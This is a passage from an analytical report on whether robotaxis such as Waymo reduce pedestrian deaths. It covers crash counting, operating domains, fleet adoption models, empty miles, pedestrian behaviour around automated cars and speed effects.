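Templeton counts the Dallas death as the third in a crash involving a Waymo car. The Argument had counted two deaths, neither of them a pedestrian's, so the Dallas victim appears to be the first pedestrian killed in such a crash.

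Whether a study counts the Dallas death against Waymo depends on the study's rules. The federal reporting order covers crashes that involve a pedestrian in any way, regardless of fault. Teoh and colleagues count a pedestrian crash only when a vehicle touches a pedestrian, and apply the same definition to human drivers. Under that rule, the SUV and the Waymo car would each have one fatal pedestrian crash, although only one person died. Koopman's method, from the previous section, would assign half a death to each.

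Either method is fair if researchers apply it to human drivers too. The national rate counts each death once, so it isn't comparable with a count that attributes a full death to Waymo for the Dallas crash.

There are so few deaths that deciding whether to count one makes a large difference. Counting one pedestrian death instead of none adds about 0.8 billion miles to the distance a fleet must drive to show that its pedestrian death rate is below the national average. At its June pace, Waymo would take nearly four years to drive those extra miles.

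The federal data include some injuries to people the robotaxi never touched. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* summarizes Waymo's report on a crash in Los Angeles in July 2026. A car hit a pedestrian, then crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo car. Waymo's report includes the pedestrian's serious injury.

In San Francisco in November 2023, a car fleeing the police ran a red light, hit a Waymo car and then struck pedestrians on the sidewalk. Waymo's report lists the highest injury severity as serious, according to The Machine Record's *A car fleeing a California Highway Patrol pursuit ran a red light*. Anyone who searches the federal data for serious injuries will find this crash, but must read the description to learn that the fleeing car hit the pedestrians.

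### Other deaths

In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of an empty Waymo car that was yielding to a pedestrian while turning right. Another vehicle then ran over the motorcyclist and killed him, and its driver fled (Boing Boing, *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona*, 2025).

Estimates of pedestrian deaths leave out a case like this because the pedestrian was unharmed. But braking for pedestrians can endanger people behind the car, particularly those following too closely, as Templeton writes that this motorcyclist was. He suggests that the robotaxi could have abandoned the turn and sped up. That would require very high confidence that speeding up wouldn't endanger the pedestrian.

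On October 22, 2026, a Tesla reportedly in "Full Self-Driving" mode killed a pedestrian, a 71-year-old man, on Interstate 80 in Vallejo, California, according to *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo* (Barmann, 2026). Despite its name, that mode requires a driver to supervise it, which makes it Level 2, so the death doesn't belong in a count for Level 4 fleets. It did happen on a freeway, though, and Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways.

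### From one crash to a rate

Herzberg's death disproves the assumption that a vehicle that detects a pedestrian will always avoid hitting them, and the Cruise crash disproves the assumption that a robotaxi does no harm after the first impact. However, neither crash shows by what percentage to lower an estimate of prevented deaths.

A single case is weak evidence of how often fatal crashes happen. If a fleet has one fatal crash over some distance, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number over that distance runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. The true rate could be anywhere from one fatal crash in 40 such distances to more than five in each.

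Crash totals don't show how safely vehicles drive unless their mileage is also known. NHTSA's *Crash scenarios involving supervised automation* (2026) sorts 1,437 light-vehicle crashes by type. In 21 of them, a vehicle ran forward into a pedestrian or an animal, and 15 of those vehicles had no safety driver. Those 21 collisions could reflect poor driving or a lot of driving.

The cases that attract investigators are also unusual. Teoh and colleagues caution that high-profile crashes may not represent the wider record of Level 4 vehicles. Nobody files a crash report when a robotaxi slows early and a pedestrian walks on unharmed, so investigations provide plenty of evidence about failures but very little about avoided crashes.

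Software changes can also remove a failure or introduce a new one. Uber revised its system after the Tempe crash, and the car in Santa Monica was running the fifth generation of Waymo's. To learn how common a particular failure is, researchers would need to know how many miles each version drove and how often it encountered a pedestrian in a situation that could trigger the failure.

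## From one vehicle to a whole country: operating domains and mixed traffic

A robotaxi fleet could avoid nearly every pedestrian death on the streets it serves and still barely change the national total, if its domain share and automated share are small.

### The same car at Level 4 and Level 5

Suppose, for illustration, that half of a country's pedestrian deaths happen inside the operating domain of a Level 4 system. Automated vehicles do 20% of the driving there, and their effectiveness is 90%. The share of deaths prevented is then:

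**50% × 20% × 90% = 9%**

A Level 5 fleet that did all the driving in the country, at the same effectiveness, would prevent ten times as many:

**100% × 100% × 90% = 90%**

The two fleets are equally good at avoiding pedestrians, so the difference comes from the domain share, which doubles, and the automated share, which rises fivefold. The table below changes one factor at a time, again with illustrative figures.

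| Case | Deaths inside the domain | Automated share there | Effectiveness | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 20% | 90% | 9% |
| Less effective cars | 50% | 20% | 70% | 7% |
| Perfect cars | 50% | 20% | 100% | 10% |
| No limits on the domain | 100% | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| All driving in the domain automated | 50% | 100% | 90% | 45% |
| Level 5 fleet doing all driving | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |

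Perfect cars would raise the share of deaths prevented by only one percentage point, because effectiveness starts at 90%. Automating all the driving inside the operating domain would add 36 points. Effectiveness would matter more with a poor system. Raising it from 30% to 60% would double the deaths prevented, as would removing the limits on the domain.

The definition of Level 5 specifies where the system can drive but not how many people use it. A Level 5 fleet that did only 20% of the driving would prevent 18% of deaths, far fewer than a Level 4 fleet that did all the driving in its smaller operating domain.

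Equal effectiveness is also a generous assumption for Level 5, which would have to handle the roads and weather that Level 4 designers left out. Over 60% of American pedestrian deaths occur on roads with speed limits of 40 mph or more. If a Level 5 fleet prevented only 60% of pedestrian deaths on those roads and 90% elsewhere, it would prevent about 72% nationally.

### Where pedestrians die and where robotaxis drive

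An analyst can estimate the domain share by counting the deaths that each of a system's limits leaves out. The weather figure below comes from the Collaborative Sciences Center for Road Safety's slides on the sensor study. The others are the NHTSA, IIHS and state figures from the first section.

| Where or when the system can't drive | Share of US pedestrian deaths left out | Year |
|---|---|---|
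| Fog, rain or snow | 10% | 2015 |
| Rural areas | 16% | 2024 |
| Interstates and freeways | 16.6% | 2024 |
| Unlit roads at night | 36% (fatal crashes) | 2020 |
| Speed limits of 40 mph or more | Over 60% | 2019 |
| Anywhere after dark | 76% | 2024 |

These groups overlap, since many rural roads are also unlit. A system that couldn't drive in bad weather, in rural areas, on freeways or on unlit roads at night would miss at least 36% of the deaths. If no death fell into more than one group, it would miss about 79%. Its domain share is therefore between 21% and 64%. The 50% in the worked example is plausible, but so is a figure below 25%. Researchers could narrow the range if they sorted the federal records of fatal crashes by all four conditions at once.

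Waymo's driverless cars operate in the dark, so darkness alone does not put a death outside their operating domain. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 41% of the crashes involving these cars happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes.

Speed limits differ more. Roads with limits of 25 mph or less had 48% of Waymo's crashes but 8% of human drivers' crashes in the same urban areas. The limit was unknown in 24% of the human cases, and leaving those out raises the 8% to 10%. Roads with limits above 45 mph had 20% of the human drivers' crashes and none of Waymo's. These figures exclude freeway crashes, which made up 22% of the human drivers' total before Teoh and colleagues removed them.

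The gap is wide enough that much of it probably reflects where the cars were driving. No mileage by speed limit was available, however, so the small share of crashes on fast roads could also reflect unusually safe driving there.

An operating domain also has geographic limits. In September 2026 Waymo opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing the total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The next month it added almost 250 square miles across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

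A pedestrian killed on a similar street in a city without robotaxis is outside today's domain, even if the technology could handle that street. For example, if robotaxi service areas had a tenth of the country's urban pedestrian deaths, the domain share would be about 8%, before accounting for any limits on freeways or weather.

The share of deaths that fall within an operating domain can change even if the technology does not. In the 2015 data used in the sensor study, 22% of the deaths with a known setting were rural (954 of 4,311). By 2024 the rural share was 16%, so a fleet confined to cities could in principle affect more of the total, although redrawn urban boundaries may explain part of the change. The freeway share was almost the same in both years, at 16.5% in 2015 and 16.6% in 2024.

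### Freeways and snow

Waymo stopped driving on freeways in May 2026 after several of its cars entered sections closed for construction. It was starting to return by late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). Road workers are among the pedestrians who die on freeways, so this kind of error is especially dangerous in construction zones.

Waymo opened to all riders in Dallas in August 2026 but had not yet begun driverless testing on the city's freeways. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) describes that testing as the last step before offering freeway routes to the public. Waymo's Level 4 cars can therefore have different domains in different cities and months. An analyst who counted freeway deaths as inside Waymo's domain in April would have had to exclude them in May.

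Measuring effectiveness on freeways also requires a separate human benchmark. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) gives different benchmark crash rates for freeways and surface streets in several urban areas. Earlier benchmarks of this kind covered only surface streets.

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) reports that the company's system could already handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, but its ability to drive in snow was still in development. A year later, Waymo began testing without drivers in downtown Detroit, according to *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* (Kast and Grainer, 2026).

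Tesla is also bringing robotaxis to the Detroit area. WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) describes the local winter as potentially one of the industry's toughest tests, and as a comparison between Tesla's cameras-only approach and Waymo's combination of cameras, lidar and radar. Waymo's first winter of fully public service in Denver is only beginning.

About 10% of American pedestrian deaths in 2015 happened in fog or precipitation of any kind, so adding snow to the operating domain would change the national figure only slightly. It would matter much more in Michigan or Finland.

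### Carrying a crash rate over to a new city

Waymo's results vary between cities. Teoh and colleagues found that its crash rate was lower than that of human drivers by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on only two Waymo crashes, and the broad benchmark for San Francisco probably understates the benefit there. Teoh and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to the places where Waymo opens next, or to other companies.

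Insurers have to deal with this problem before a fleet's first day in a city, because they must set a price. For this purpose, Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, analyzed 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. The method estimates each city's crash rate as a mixture of its own record and the average for all the cities. In simplified form, the weight on the city's own record is:

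**weight = *n* × τ² ÷ (*n* × τ² + 1)**

Here *n* is the number of crashes in the city and τ measures how much true crash rates differ between cities. The weight is near 0 for a new city and approaches 1 as the city records more crashes. The weights for the four areas ran from 0.12 to 0.46, so all four estimates depended more on the average than on the area's own crashes.

The weights would be far smaller for pedestrian crashes, which made up about 5% of the robotaxi crashes in the IIHS sample. If pedestrian crash rates varied between cities as much as overall rates do, having 95% fewer crashes to count would reduce a weight of 0.46 to about 0.04. A fleet's early pedestrian record in a new city therefore provides almost no information by itself.

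Jang also tried to identify similar cities, using a machine-learning model to compare the road layout, population, land use and past crashes of areas about 460 meters across. An estimate for a new city could then give more weight to data from similar cities. Jang calculated that this would produce a detectable improvement with about twelve cities in service. Waymo now has 14, though the newest have little mileage. Jang made estimates in advance for Miami, Boston and Denver, so Denver's results may soon provide a test of the method.

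### How much of the driving is automated

The automated share of miles driven is the factor furthest from 100%. At its June 2026 pace of 4 million miles a week, Waymo drives about 200 million miles a year. The death counts and rates in the first section imply that Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so Waymo's share is about one mile in 15,000.

At the national rate, human drivers would kill about one pedestrian every two years if they drove as many miles as Waymo does. Even at three times that rate, a fleet of this size that never killed a pedestrian would prevent only one or two deaths a year. Waymo's share of miles driven is larger where its cars operate, but in the urban areas of the IIHS study it was still only about one mile in 4,400 from 2021 to 2024.

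Waymo's service is growing quickly. It gave a record 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. But nearly half the miles had no passenger, so a mile of robotaxi driving may replace much less than a mile of human driving.

Private cars change more slowly, because most of them stay on the road for many years. *Quantifying the Impact of Deployments of Autonomous Vehicles and Intelligent Roads* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) models this turnover for China. It projects annual sales of about 30 million vehicles and a fleet of 512 million in 2040. At that rate, replacing every vehicle would take about 17 years.

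Under the Chinese industry plan used in the projection, every new vehicle has some degree of automation by 2035. Yet 10% of vehicles on the road in 2040 still have none. The fully automated share rises from 3.4% in 2030 to only 37% in 2040. Robotaxis could raise the fully automated share of miles faster than the share of vehicles, since a robotaxi can drive for most of the day, but every vehicle in the model has the same annual mileage.

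### Smart roads in the model of China

Tan and colleagues combine the fleet forecast with an estimate of how effective each kind of vehicle is. Effectiveness also depends on whether the road is "intelligent", meaning that roadside sensors send information to vehicles, and on whether vehicles can communicate with each other.

| Vehicle | Ordinary road | With communication between vehicles | Intelligent road | Both |
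|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partially automated | 55.6% | 74.7% | 94.6% | 96.7% |
| Fully automated | 89.1% | 92.3% | 98.3% | 98.8% |

On ordinary roads, fully automated vehicles would prevent about 33% of all road deaths in 2040 (36.6% × 89.1%), and partially automated vehicles another 15%. If every road were intelligent, their combined total would rise from 47% to 61%, mostly because of the partially automated vehicles, which have more room to improve. In 2030, on ordinary roads, the two groups would prevent only about 11% of deaths. Vehicles with simpler systems would add to each total.

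The model has no term for operating domain, so a fully automated vehicle drives itself wherever it goes, which makes it a Level 5 vehicle in practice. If the system could operate only where half the deaths happen, its contribution in 2040 would fall from 33% to 16%.

The effectiveness figures come from a companion study, *An Evaluation of the Safety Effectiveness and Cost of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). The study combined 14 kinds of equipment, mostly cameras, radars and lidars on the car or at the roadside, with 52 safety functions such as automatic braking. It took the success rate of each function from nearly a hundred earlier papers and allowed for sensors that don't work in bad weather or darkness.

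Their formula assumes that the sensors fail independently. If two sensors each prevent 50% of crashes, for example, it gives 75% for the pair. But a person in dark clothes behind a parked van may be hard for both to detect, and if the two always failed in the same cases, the pair would prevent only 50%. A roadside sensor on the far side of the van could provide an independent view, which is a good argument for intelligent roads where many people cross.

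The companion study groups pedestrian and cyclist crashes into one type and weights each crash type by its share of all crashes. The national model then applies the combined figure to deaths, so it can't show how many pedestrian deaths automation would prevent. If pedestrian deaths are harder to prevent than the average crash, 89.1% is too high for them.

Tan and colleagues tested 26 combinations of automated vehicles, intelligent roads and communication. In six of them, road casualties fell by half between 2020 and 2030, which is the United Nations target. All six required every vehicle, including old ones, to have communication equipment by 2025. The most ambitious road scenario has 6.5 million kilometers of intelligent road by 2030, more than China's entire road network in 2021 (5.8 million kilometers). Communication between vehicles would also do little directly to protect pedestrians,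 who have no transmitters.

### The deaths that remain while people still drive

In the worked Level 4 example, automated driving prevents 9 of every 100 pedestrian deaths. Of the 91 that remain, 50 happen outside the operating domain, 40 happen inside it but involve human drivers, who still do 80% of the driving there, and only one involves an automated vehicle. If better automatic brakes prevented a quarter of the 90 deaths that involve human drivers, they would save 22 or 23 people, more than twice as many as the automated fleet does.

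Pedestrians gain more slowly from a partly automated fleet than people in cars do. A crash between two vehicles offers two chances of avoidance, since either vehicle might prevent it. If a share *A* of vehicles is automated and vehicles meet at random, the share of such encounters with at least one automated vehicle is:

**1 − (1 − *A*)²**

When 20% of vehicles are automated, 36% of random encounters between two vehicles involve at least one automated vehicle. At 50% automation, the share is 75%. A pedestrian usually meets one vehicle at a time, so the shares for pedestrian encounters are 20% and 50%. A forecast for all road deaths will therefore tend to be too optimistic for pedestrians during the decades of mixed traffic, even if automated cars avoid people and vehicles equally well.

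An automated car also can't control what other drivers do, as the Dallas crash showed. It may stop for someone crossing a four-lane road while a driver in the next lane keeps going.

Even a small change in the danger posed by the remaining human drivers would matter, because they still do most of the driving. If human drivers inside the domain killed 5% more pedestrians per mile, perhaps because they misjudged how automated cars behave, the 40 deaths would become 42 and the fleet's net effect would fall from 9% to 7%.

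### Simulated mixed traffic in Japan

Researchers at the Japan Automobile Research Institute tried to capture these interactions by simulating traffic in part of Tsukuba, a city northeast of Tokyo. The simulation ran up to 500 vehicles and pedestrians at a time on a 6-by-3-kilometer map. Simulated drivers sometimes failed to pay attention or misjudged a situation, and simulated pedestrians sometimes crossed without looking. These errors caused the crashes, which were not scripted in advance.

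The researchers ran the traffic for 80,000 kilometers with human drivers only, then repeated it with more and more technology. In the last run, 75% of vehicles were at Level 4 and the other 25% had automatic braking and lane departure warnings. Crashes fell from 859 to 156, and estimated deaths fell from 18 to 5. Pedestrians accounted for three of those five deaths.

Collisions between vehicles traveling along the same road fell sharply, as did lane departures. The benefit for pedestrians was less clear, and pedestrian crashes made up a growing share of the total. This fits the argument that pedestrians benefit more slowly, although three deaths are too few to measure how much more slowly. In some of the mixed runs, the human drivers' crash rate also rose.

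The simulated Level 4 cars had no sensing errors or delays, so the researchers considered the results overestimates. The simulated human drivers crashed about once every 58 miles, thousands of times as often as real drivers. Only the comparison between runs is meaningful, and only if automation removes the same proportion of the simulated drivers' exaggerated errors as of real drivers' errors.

The same group extended the method to all of Japan, using a large city, a smaller city and a rural town as models. The results are in a set of slides, *Impact Assessment (Traffic Accident Reduction)* (Uchida, 2019), in which automatic braking and warnings count as Level 1.

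| No system | Levels 1 and 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Fall in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| 25% | 40% | 25% | 10% | 53% |
| 0% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 64% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 86% |

The slides show pedestrian results only as bars in a chart. The percentages apply to five types of crash that accounted for 65% of Japan's road deaths. If automation had no effect on the other 35%, the 86% would equal 56% of all road deaths. As in the model of China, nothing limits where the Level 4 cars can drive.

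In the second scenario, deaths fall by 50% although half the vehicles have no system. Pedestrian deaths could hardly fall that much, because even if the systems in the other half were perfect, drivers without one would be as dangerous as before. Deaths in collisions between vehicles could fall by more than half, and chance may also explain part of the result. In the next scenario, another quarter of the fleet has the system, but the reduction in deaths grows by only three percentage points. Uchida cautions that stable results would require longer simulations.

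These runs assumed that drivers used the systems properly. *A Nationwide Impact Assessment of Automated Driving Systems on Traffic Safety* (Kitajima, Chouchane and colleagues, 2022) added drivers who trusted the automation too much or too little. Both could reduce the benefit, but casualties and deaths still fell significantly compared with human driving alone. Misplaced trust is mainly a problem at Levels 2 and 3, where a person has to supervise or take over. It does not arise in a Level 4 car inside its operating domain, but a similar problem would arise at the edge of that domain if the owner had to drive from there.

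### Deploying early or waiting

Because the cars on the road are replaced slowly, a delay in introducing automated cars can lead to more deaths decades later. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argue this in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a study of how safe automated cars should be before they go on sale. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarizes two of their scenarios for the United States.

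| | Introduce early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| First sales | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at first | 10% better than an average driver | Nearly perfect |
| About 90% better than an average driver | By 2035 | From the start |
| 80% of all miles automated | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves examined, introducing automated cars early saved more lives over the long term. In most, it also saved more in the near term. They reason that the cars improve with experience, so early introduction makes them safer sooner.

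The objection is that the answer depends on assumptions about adoption and improvement that nobody could check in 2017. A simplified calculation shows how much these assumptions matter. If adoption rises in a straight line to 80% and then stops, and yearly deaths without automation stay constant, early introduction saves 1.9 times as many lives as waiting, the same ratio as in RAND's two scenarios.

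Most of the advantage comes after 2040, when the early fleet does 40% of the driving and the late one is just starting. But the two policies would save equal numbers of lives by 2070 if the early cars never became more than about 46% safer than human drivers, or if they took about 80 years, instead of 40, to reach 80% of miles. Early introduction can therefore save more lives even if the assumptions are quite wrong, but it could save fewer if the technology stalled or the public rejected it.

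Kalra acknowledged the second danger, that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry. She said the best time to introduce the cars was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. Later events give her worry some support. Teoh and colleagues write that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programs. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband co-founded the robotics company Nuro and had worked on Google's driverless cars, and said that neither he nor the companies had influenced the research.

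Automated driving has so far improved faster than in the early scenario, but adoption has been much slower. Waymo already reports 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers, although only within its operating domain. If automated cars' share of American driving rose in a straight line to 80% in 2060, it would be about 12% in 2026. Adoption would probably start more slowly than that, but Waymo's share, one mile in 15,000, is far below 12%. For Waymo, how quickly it can expand now matters more than whether to deploy a barely better car or wait for an excellent one. Companies with weaker systems still face that choice.

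Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe a model that lets users vary adoption, travel demand and the cars' safety over time. It estimates total road deaths, and a car that is 10% safer overall could still be worse for pedestrians, who are 18% of those killed on American roads. If pedestrian deaths per mile rose by 20% while all other deaths per mile fell by 17%, the total would still fall by about 10%. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, argues that a net reduction in harm is only the starting point for deciding whether the cars are safe enough.

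## Changes in walking and driving that the estimates hold constant

Nearly every estimate assumes that automation would not change how much people drive and walk. But car travel becomes more attractive when nobody has to drive, and pedestrians are more tempted to step into the road when they can rely on cars to stop.

### Deaths per mile and total deaths

A fleet can kill fewer pedestrians per mile without reducing the total, because:

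**pedestrian deaths = deaths per mile × miles driven**

If automation cuts deaths per mile by 50%, the total returns to its old level when mileage doubles. For a cut of any size *c*, written as a fraction:

**extra mileage that cancels the cut = *c* ÷ (1 − *c*)**

| Cut in deaths per mile | Extra mileage that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 68% | 213% |
| 80% | 400% |
| 93% | about 1,330% |

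Extra travel could therefore cancel the gain from a slightly safer fleet. It would matter much less for a fleet like Waymo's, if the 93% reduction in pedestrian injury crashes also applies to deaths. The formula also gives an extra mile the same risk as an average mile, although a mile on a freeway usually endangers fewer pedestrians than a mile spent circling downtown.

### Empty miles

Robotaxis add mileage by driving without passengers. Waymo has to report its empty miles in California. According to Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, its cars drove 86 million miles there from August 2023 to December 2025, about 54% of them with a passenger. That share rose from 36% in the first month to between 55% and 57% in late 2025, and empty miles per trip fell from 5.1 to 2.8.

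Part of that improvement has since disappeared. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's California miles had no rider, up from 41.1% in the second. Hubbard reports that total mileage rose by 18% while rides fell by 3%. He suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was moving cars into position for new service areas.

Human ride-hailing drivers also cover many miles without a passenger. *How Much Ridehail Travel Is Deadheading?* (Young, Allen and Wang, 2026) puts the empty share of ride-hailing distance in Toronto at about a third in 2025, and Abdelhalim cites an American estimate of over 40%. The mileage a robotaxi adds therefore depends on how its passenger would otherwise have traveled.

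Some passengers would not otherwise have gone by car. 48 Hills, a San Francisco news site, describes a California survey of human-driven ride-hailing that used an app to track 9,600 people. Over half of the ride-hailing trips replaced transit, walking, cycling or carpooling, or created new vehicle miles.

If 47.9% of its miles are empty, a robotaxi drives 1.92 miles for every mile with a passenger. The table shows how that changes the benefit in three cases. The 93% is Waymo's figure for pedestrian injury crashes. The 68% is the reduction Teoh and colleagues found for all police-reportable crashes, used here as an example of a less effective system.

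| What the robotaxi trips replace | Robotaxi miles per mile replaced | Net change in deaths if deaths per mile fall by 93% | If they fall by 68% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing with a third of its miles empty | 1.28 | −91% | −59% |
| Trips in private cars | 1.92 | −87% | −39% |
| Private car trips in half of cases, no car trip in the rest | 3.84 | −73% | +23% |

The last row is somewhat pessimistic, because carpools are also cars and buses sometimes hit pedestrians. But it shows how a fleet with far fewer crashes per mile could still increase the number of pedestrians killed.

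David Zipper, whose comparison of robotaxi deaths The Argument criticized, told Streetsblog San Francisco (2026) that the empty miles "seem to counteract the safety claims" of the companies. Empty miles offset only a small part of the safety benefit at Waymo's measured rate, but they would offset nearly half of it for a fleet that had a 68% lower rate and replaced private cars.

Cities can influence this mileage by deciding whether robotaxis may wait at the curb between trips. *The Robotaxi Curb Dilemma* (Hubbard, 2026) describes a simulation of 1,700 robotaxis serving 68,000 trips a day in San Francisco. The fleet drove about 565,000 kilometers a day when the cars could not wait at the curb, and less when they could. However, a line of waiting robotaxis can hide pedestrians, as other parked cars do.

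### A week with a chauffeur

Privately owned automated cars could also add mileage because their owners could send them on errands. To imitate such a car, researchers gave 43 households in the Sacramento area a chauffeur for one or two weeks. *Real-World Simulations of Life with an Autonomous Vehicle Suggest Increased Mobility* (Harb, Walker and Malik, 2021) reports that the households' vehicle mileage rose by 60%. Over half of the increase came from trips with only the chauffeur in the car, for example when a family sent it home to avoid parking fees. The study's official record, *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment* (Harb, 2022), reports that the number of trips rose by 25% and that 85% of the added trips carried only the chauffeur.

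If mileage rose by 60%, a 37.5% cut in deaths per mile would leave total deaths unchanged, while a 93% cut would still reduce them by 89%.

The 60% could be too high, because a family with a chauffeur for one week may fit in outings that it would normally spread over several months. It could also be too low, because a week doesn't give people time to move farther from work in response to an easier commute, and such moves could add much more driving in the long run.

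Some of the extra travel is a benefit in itself. Travel increased most in retirees' households, by 121%, and older and disabled participants said they had more freedom to travel at night. Taking a car instead of walking along an unlit arterial road also lowers a person's risk of dying as a pedestrian.

### Fewer deaths because fewer people walk

Households with a chauffeur also walked less. If the risk per mile walked stayed the same, a 10% fall in walking would reduce pedestrian deaths by 10%, and an analyst who looked only at the death count would wrongly credit automation with making streets safer.

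Deaths could also fall by less than the risk per mile if people walked more. If safer cars halved the risk per mile walked and people responded by walking 50% more, deaths would fall by only 25%. A good forecast would therefore give both the number of deaths and the risk per mile walked. Slides from the Collaborative Sciences Center for Road Safety raise the possibility that walking could decrease or increase. Automated ride-hailing could draw people away from walking, or space-efficient cars could free road and parking space for other uses.

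### Crossing in front of a car that will stop

In their sensor study, Combs and colleagues assumed that pedestrians would behave around automated cars as they do now. Adam Millard-Ball, then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, argued that they would not. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018), first published online in 2016, analyzed crossing the road as a game of "chicken", in which each side would rather go first but neither wants a collision.

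| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | The pedestrian saves time and the car loses some | Collision |
| **Pedestrian waits** | Both lose time | The car saves time and the pedestrian loses some |

The pedestrian has far more to lose from a collision. In simplified form, it makes sense to step out only if:

**benefit of crossing now > chance that the car will not yield × harm from being hit**

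Someone who considers being hit a million times as bad as waiting for a gap should cross only if the chance that the car keeps going is below one in a million. The chance is higher with human drivers, because some are drunk or looking at a phone. In Millard-Ball's model, the pedestrian therefore waits for an ordinary car but crosses in front of an automated one, as UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change* explains.

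Millard-Ball was mainly concerned with traffic. He expected automated cars to be slow in city centers because people would keep stepping in front of them. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes him comparing this to driving down a street "filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children".

More crossings need not mean more deaths, since in the model people cross more only because each crossing has become safer. The danger is that pedestrians will misjudge when it is safe to cross. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary of the paper, Millard-Ball (2016) adds the condition that the car must have enough distance to brake. In the earlier stopping-distance example, the automated car stopped in time at 25 mph but not at 45 mph, so pedestrians who get used to stepping in front of cars on slow downtown streets could be killed doing the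 same on a faster arterial road.

Pedestrians also have to know which cars are automated. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* cites a passage in Millard-Ball's paper saying that people may not be able to tell while automated cars are still becoming common, and may wait to make sure a car has seen them. Today's robotaxis are easier to recognize because they have conspicuous sensors and an empty driver's seat, but private automated cars that look like any other car could be hard to identify.

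Even a pedestrian who correctly identifies a robotaxi can't count on the driver in the next lane. When a driver passes a stopped vehicle that hides someone crossing, safety researchers call it a "multiple threat", and PBIC notes that such situations often lead to serious crashes. If a share *A* of vehicles is automated and they mix at random, the chance that a person crossing *n* lanes meets only automated ones, with one vehicle in each lane, is:

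***A*ⁿ**

When half of all vehicles are automated, the chance that the approaching vehicles in all four lanes of a road are automated is 6%. When 90% are automated, it is still only 66%. Many human drivers also yield, so the other crossings are not all dangerous, but pedestrians there lack the near-certainty that vehicles will yield, on which Millard-Ball's argument depends.

Waymo's record provides some indirect evidence. Its count of pedestrian injury crashes is far below the human benchmark, and that count includes any crashes in which people stepped out because they expected the car to stop. If such behavior is common, it has not led to many injuries from Waymo's cars. The count would not include a pedestrian who walked in front of a stopped Waymo and was then hit only by the car beside it.

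Direct observations in these sources are much weaker. The Collaborative Sciences Center for Road Safety's published record of Combs's 2018 talk includes an audience member's comment that Google had already seen people game its cars, but gives no details.

Designers could also make the cars drive less predictably or wait less. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck. This doesn't show that they yield less to pedestrians, but if they did, pedestrians would have less reason to step out in front of them. The cars might also drive less cautiously, and caution helped them avoid crashes in the Chandler simulations.

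Governments could respond by restricting pedestrians instead. Millard-Ball describes a future with fewer crosswalks, more fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking. According to Scientific American, pedestrians who broke the law in that scenario would bear most of the liability for crashes. Fences might prevent some deaths, but they would do so by making walking harder and keeping traffic fast. In another scenario, people keep driving themselves because automated cars are too slow, which would lower the share of driving that is automated.

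### Faster roads or calmer traffic

The Collaborative Sciences Center's slides list higher speed limits among the possible effects of automation. Campolettano, Kusano and Victor (2025), in *Potential Safety Benefits Associated with Speed Limit Compliance*, use a formula that shows how much this could matter:

**new deaths ÷ old deaths = e^(0.08 × change in average speed in km/h)**

Traffic that moves 5 km/h slower has 33% fewer fatal crashes. If average speed rose by 5 mph (about 8 km/h), deaths would rise by 90%, which would cancel a 47% cut in deaths per mile. Researchers fitted the formula behind these figures to human drivers and all road users, so it gives only a rough idea of the effect on pedestrians in automated traffic. Raising a speed limit has a smaller effect than raising actual speeds by the same amount. Campolettano and colleagues cite an IIHS study in which raising a state's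 maximum limit by 5 mph increased the death rate by 8% on interstates and freeways and 3% on other roads.

Waymo's cars are now more likely to slow traffic down. Campolettano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, used its cars' sensors to measure the speeds of oncoming vehicles in Phoenix and San Francisco over two days in 2024. Between 33% and 49% of human drivers were speeding, depending on the city and the speed limit. The researchers estimated that if everyone drove at the speeds of Waymo's cars, deaths on the streets they studied would fall by 30%, or 82 a year.

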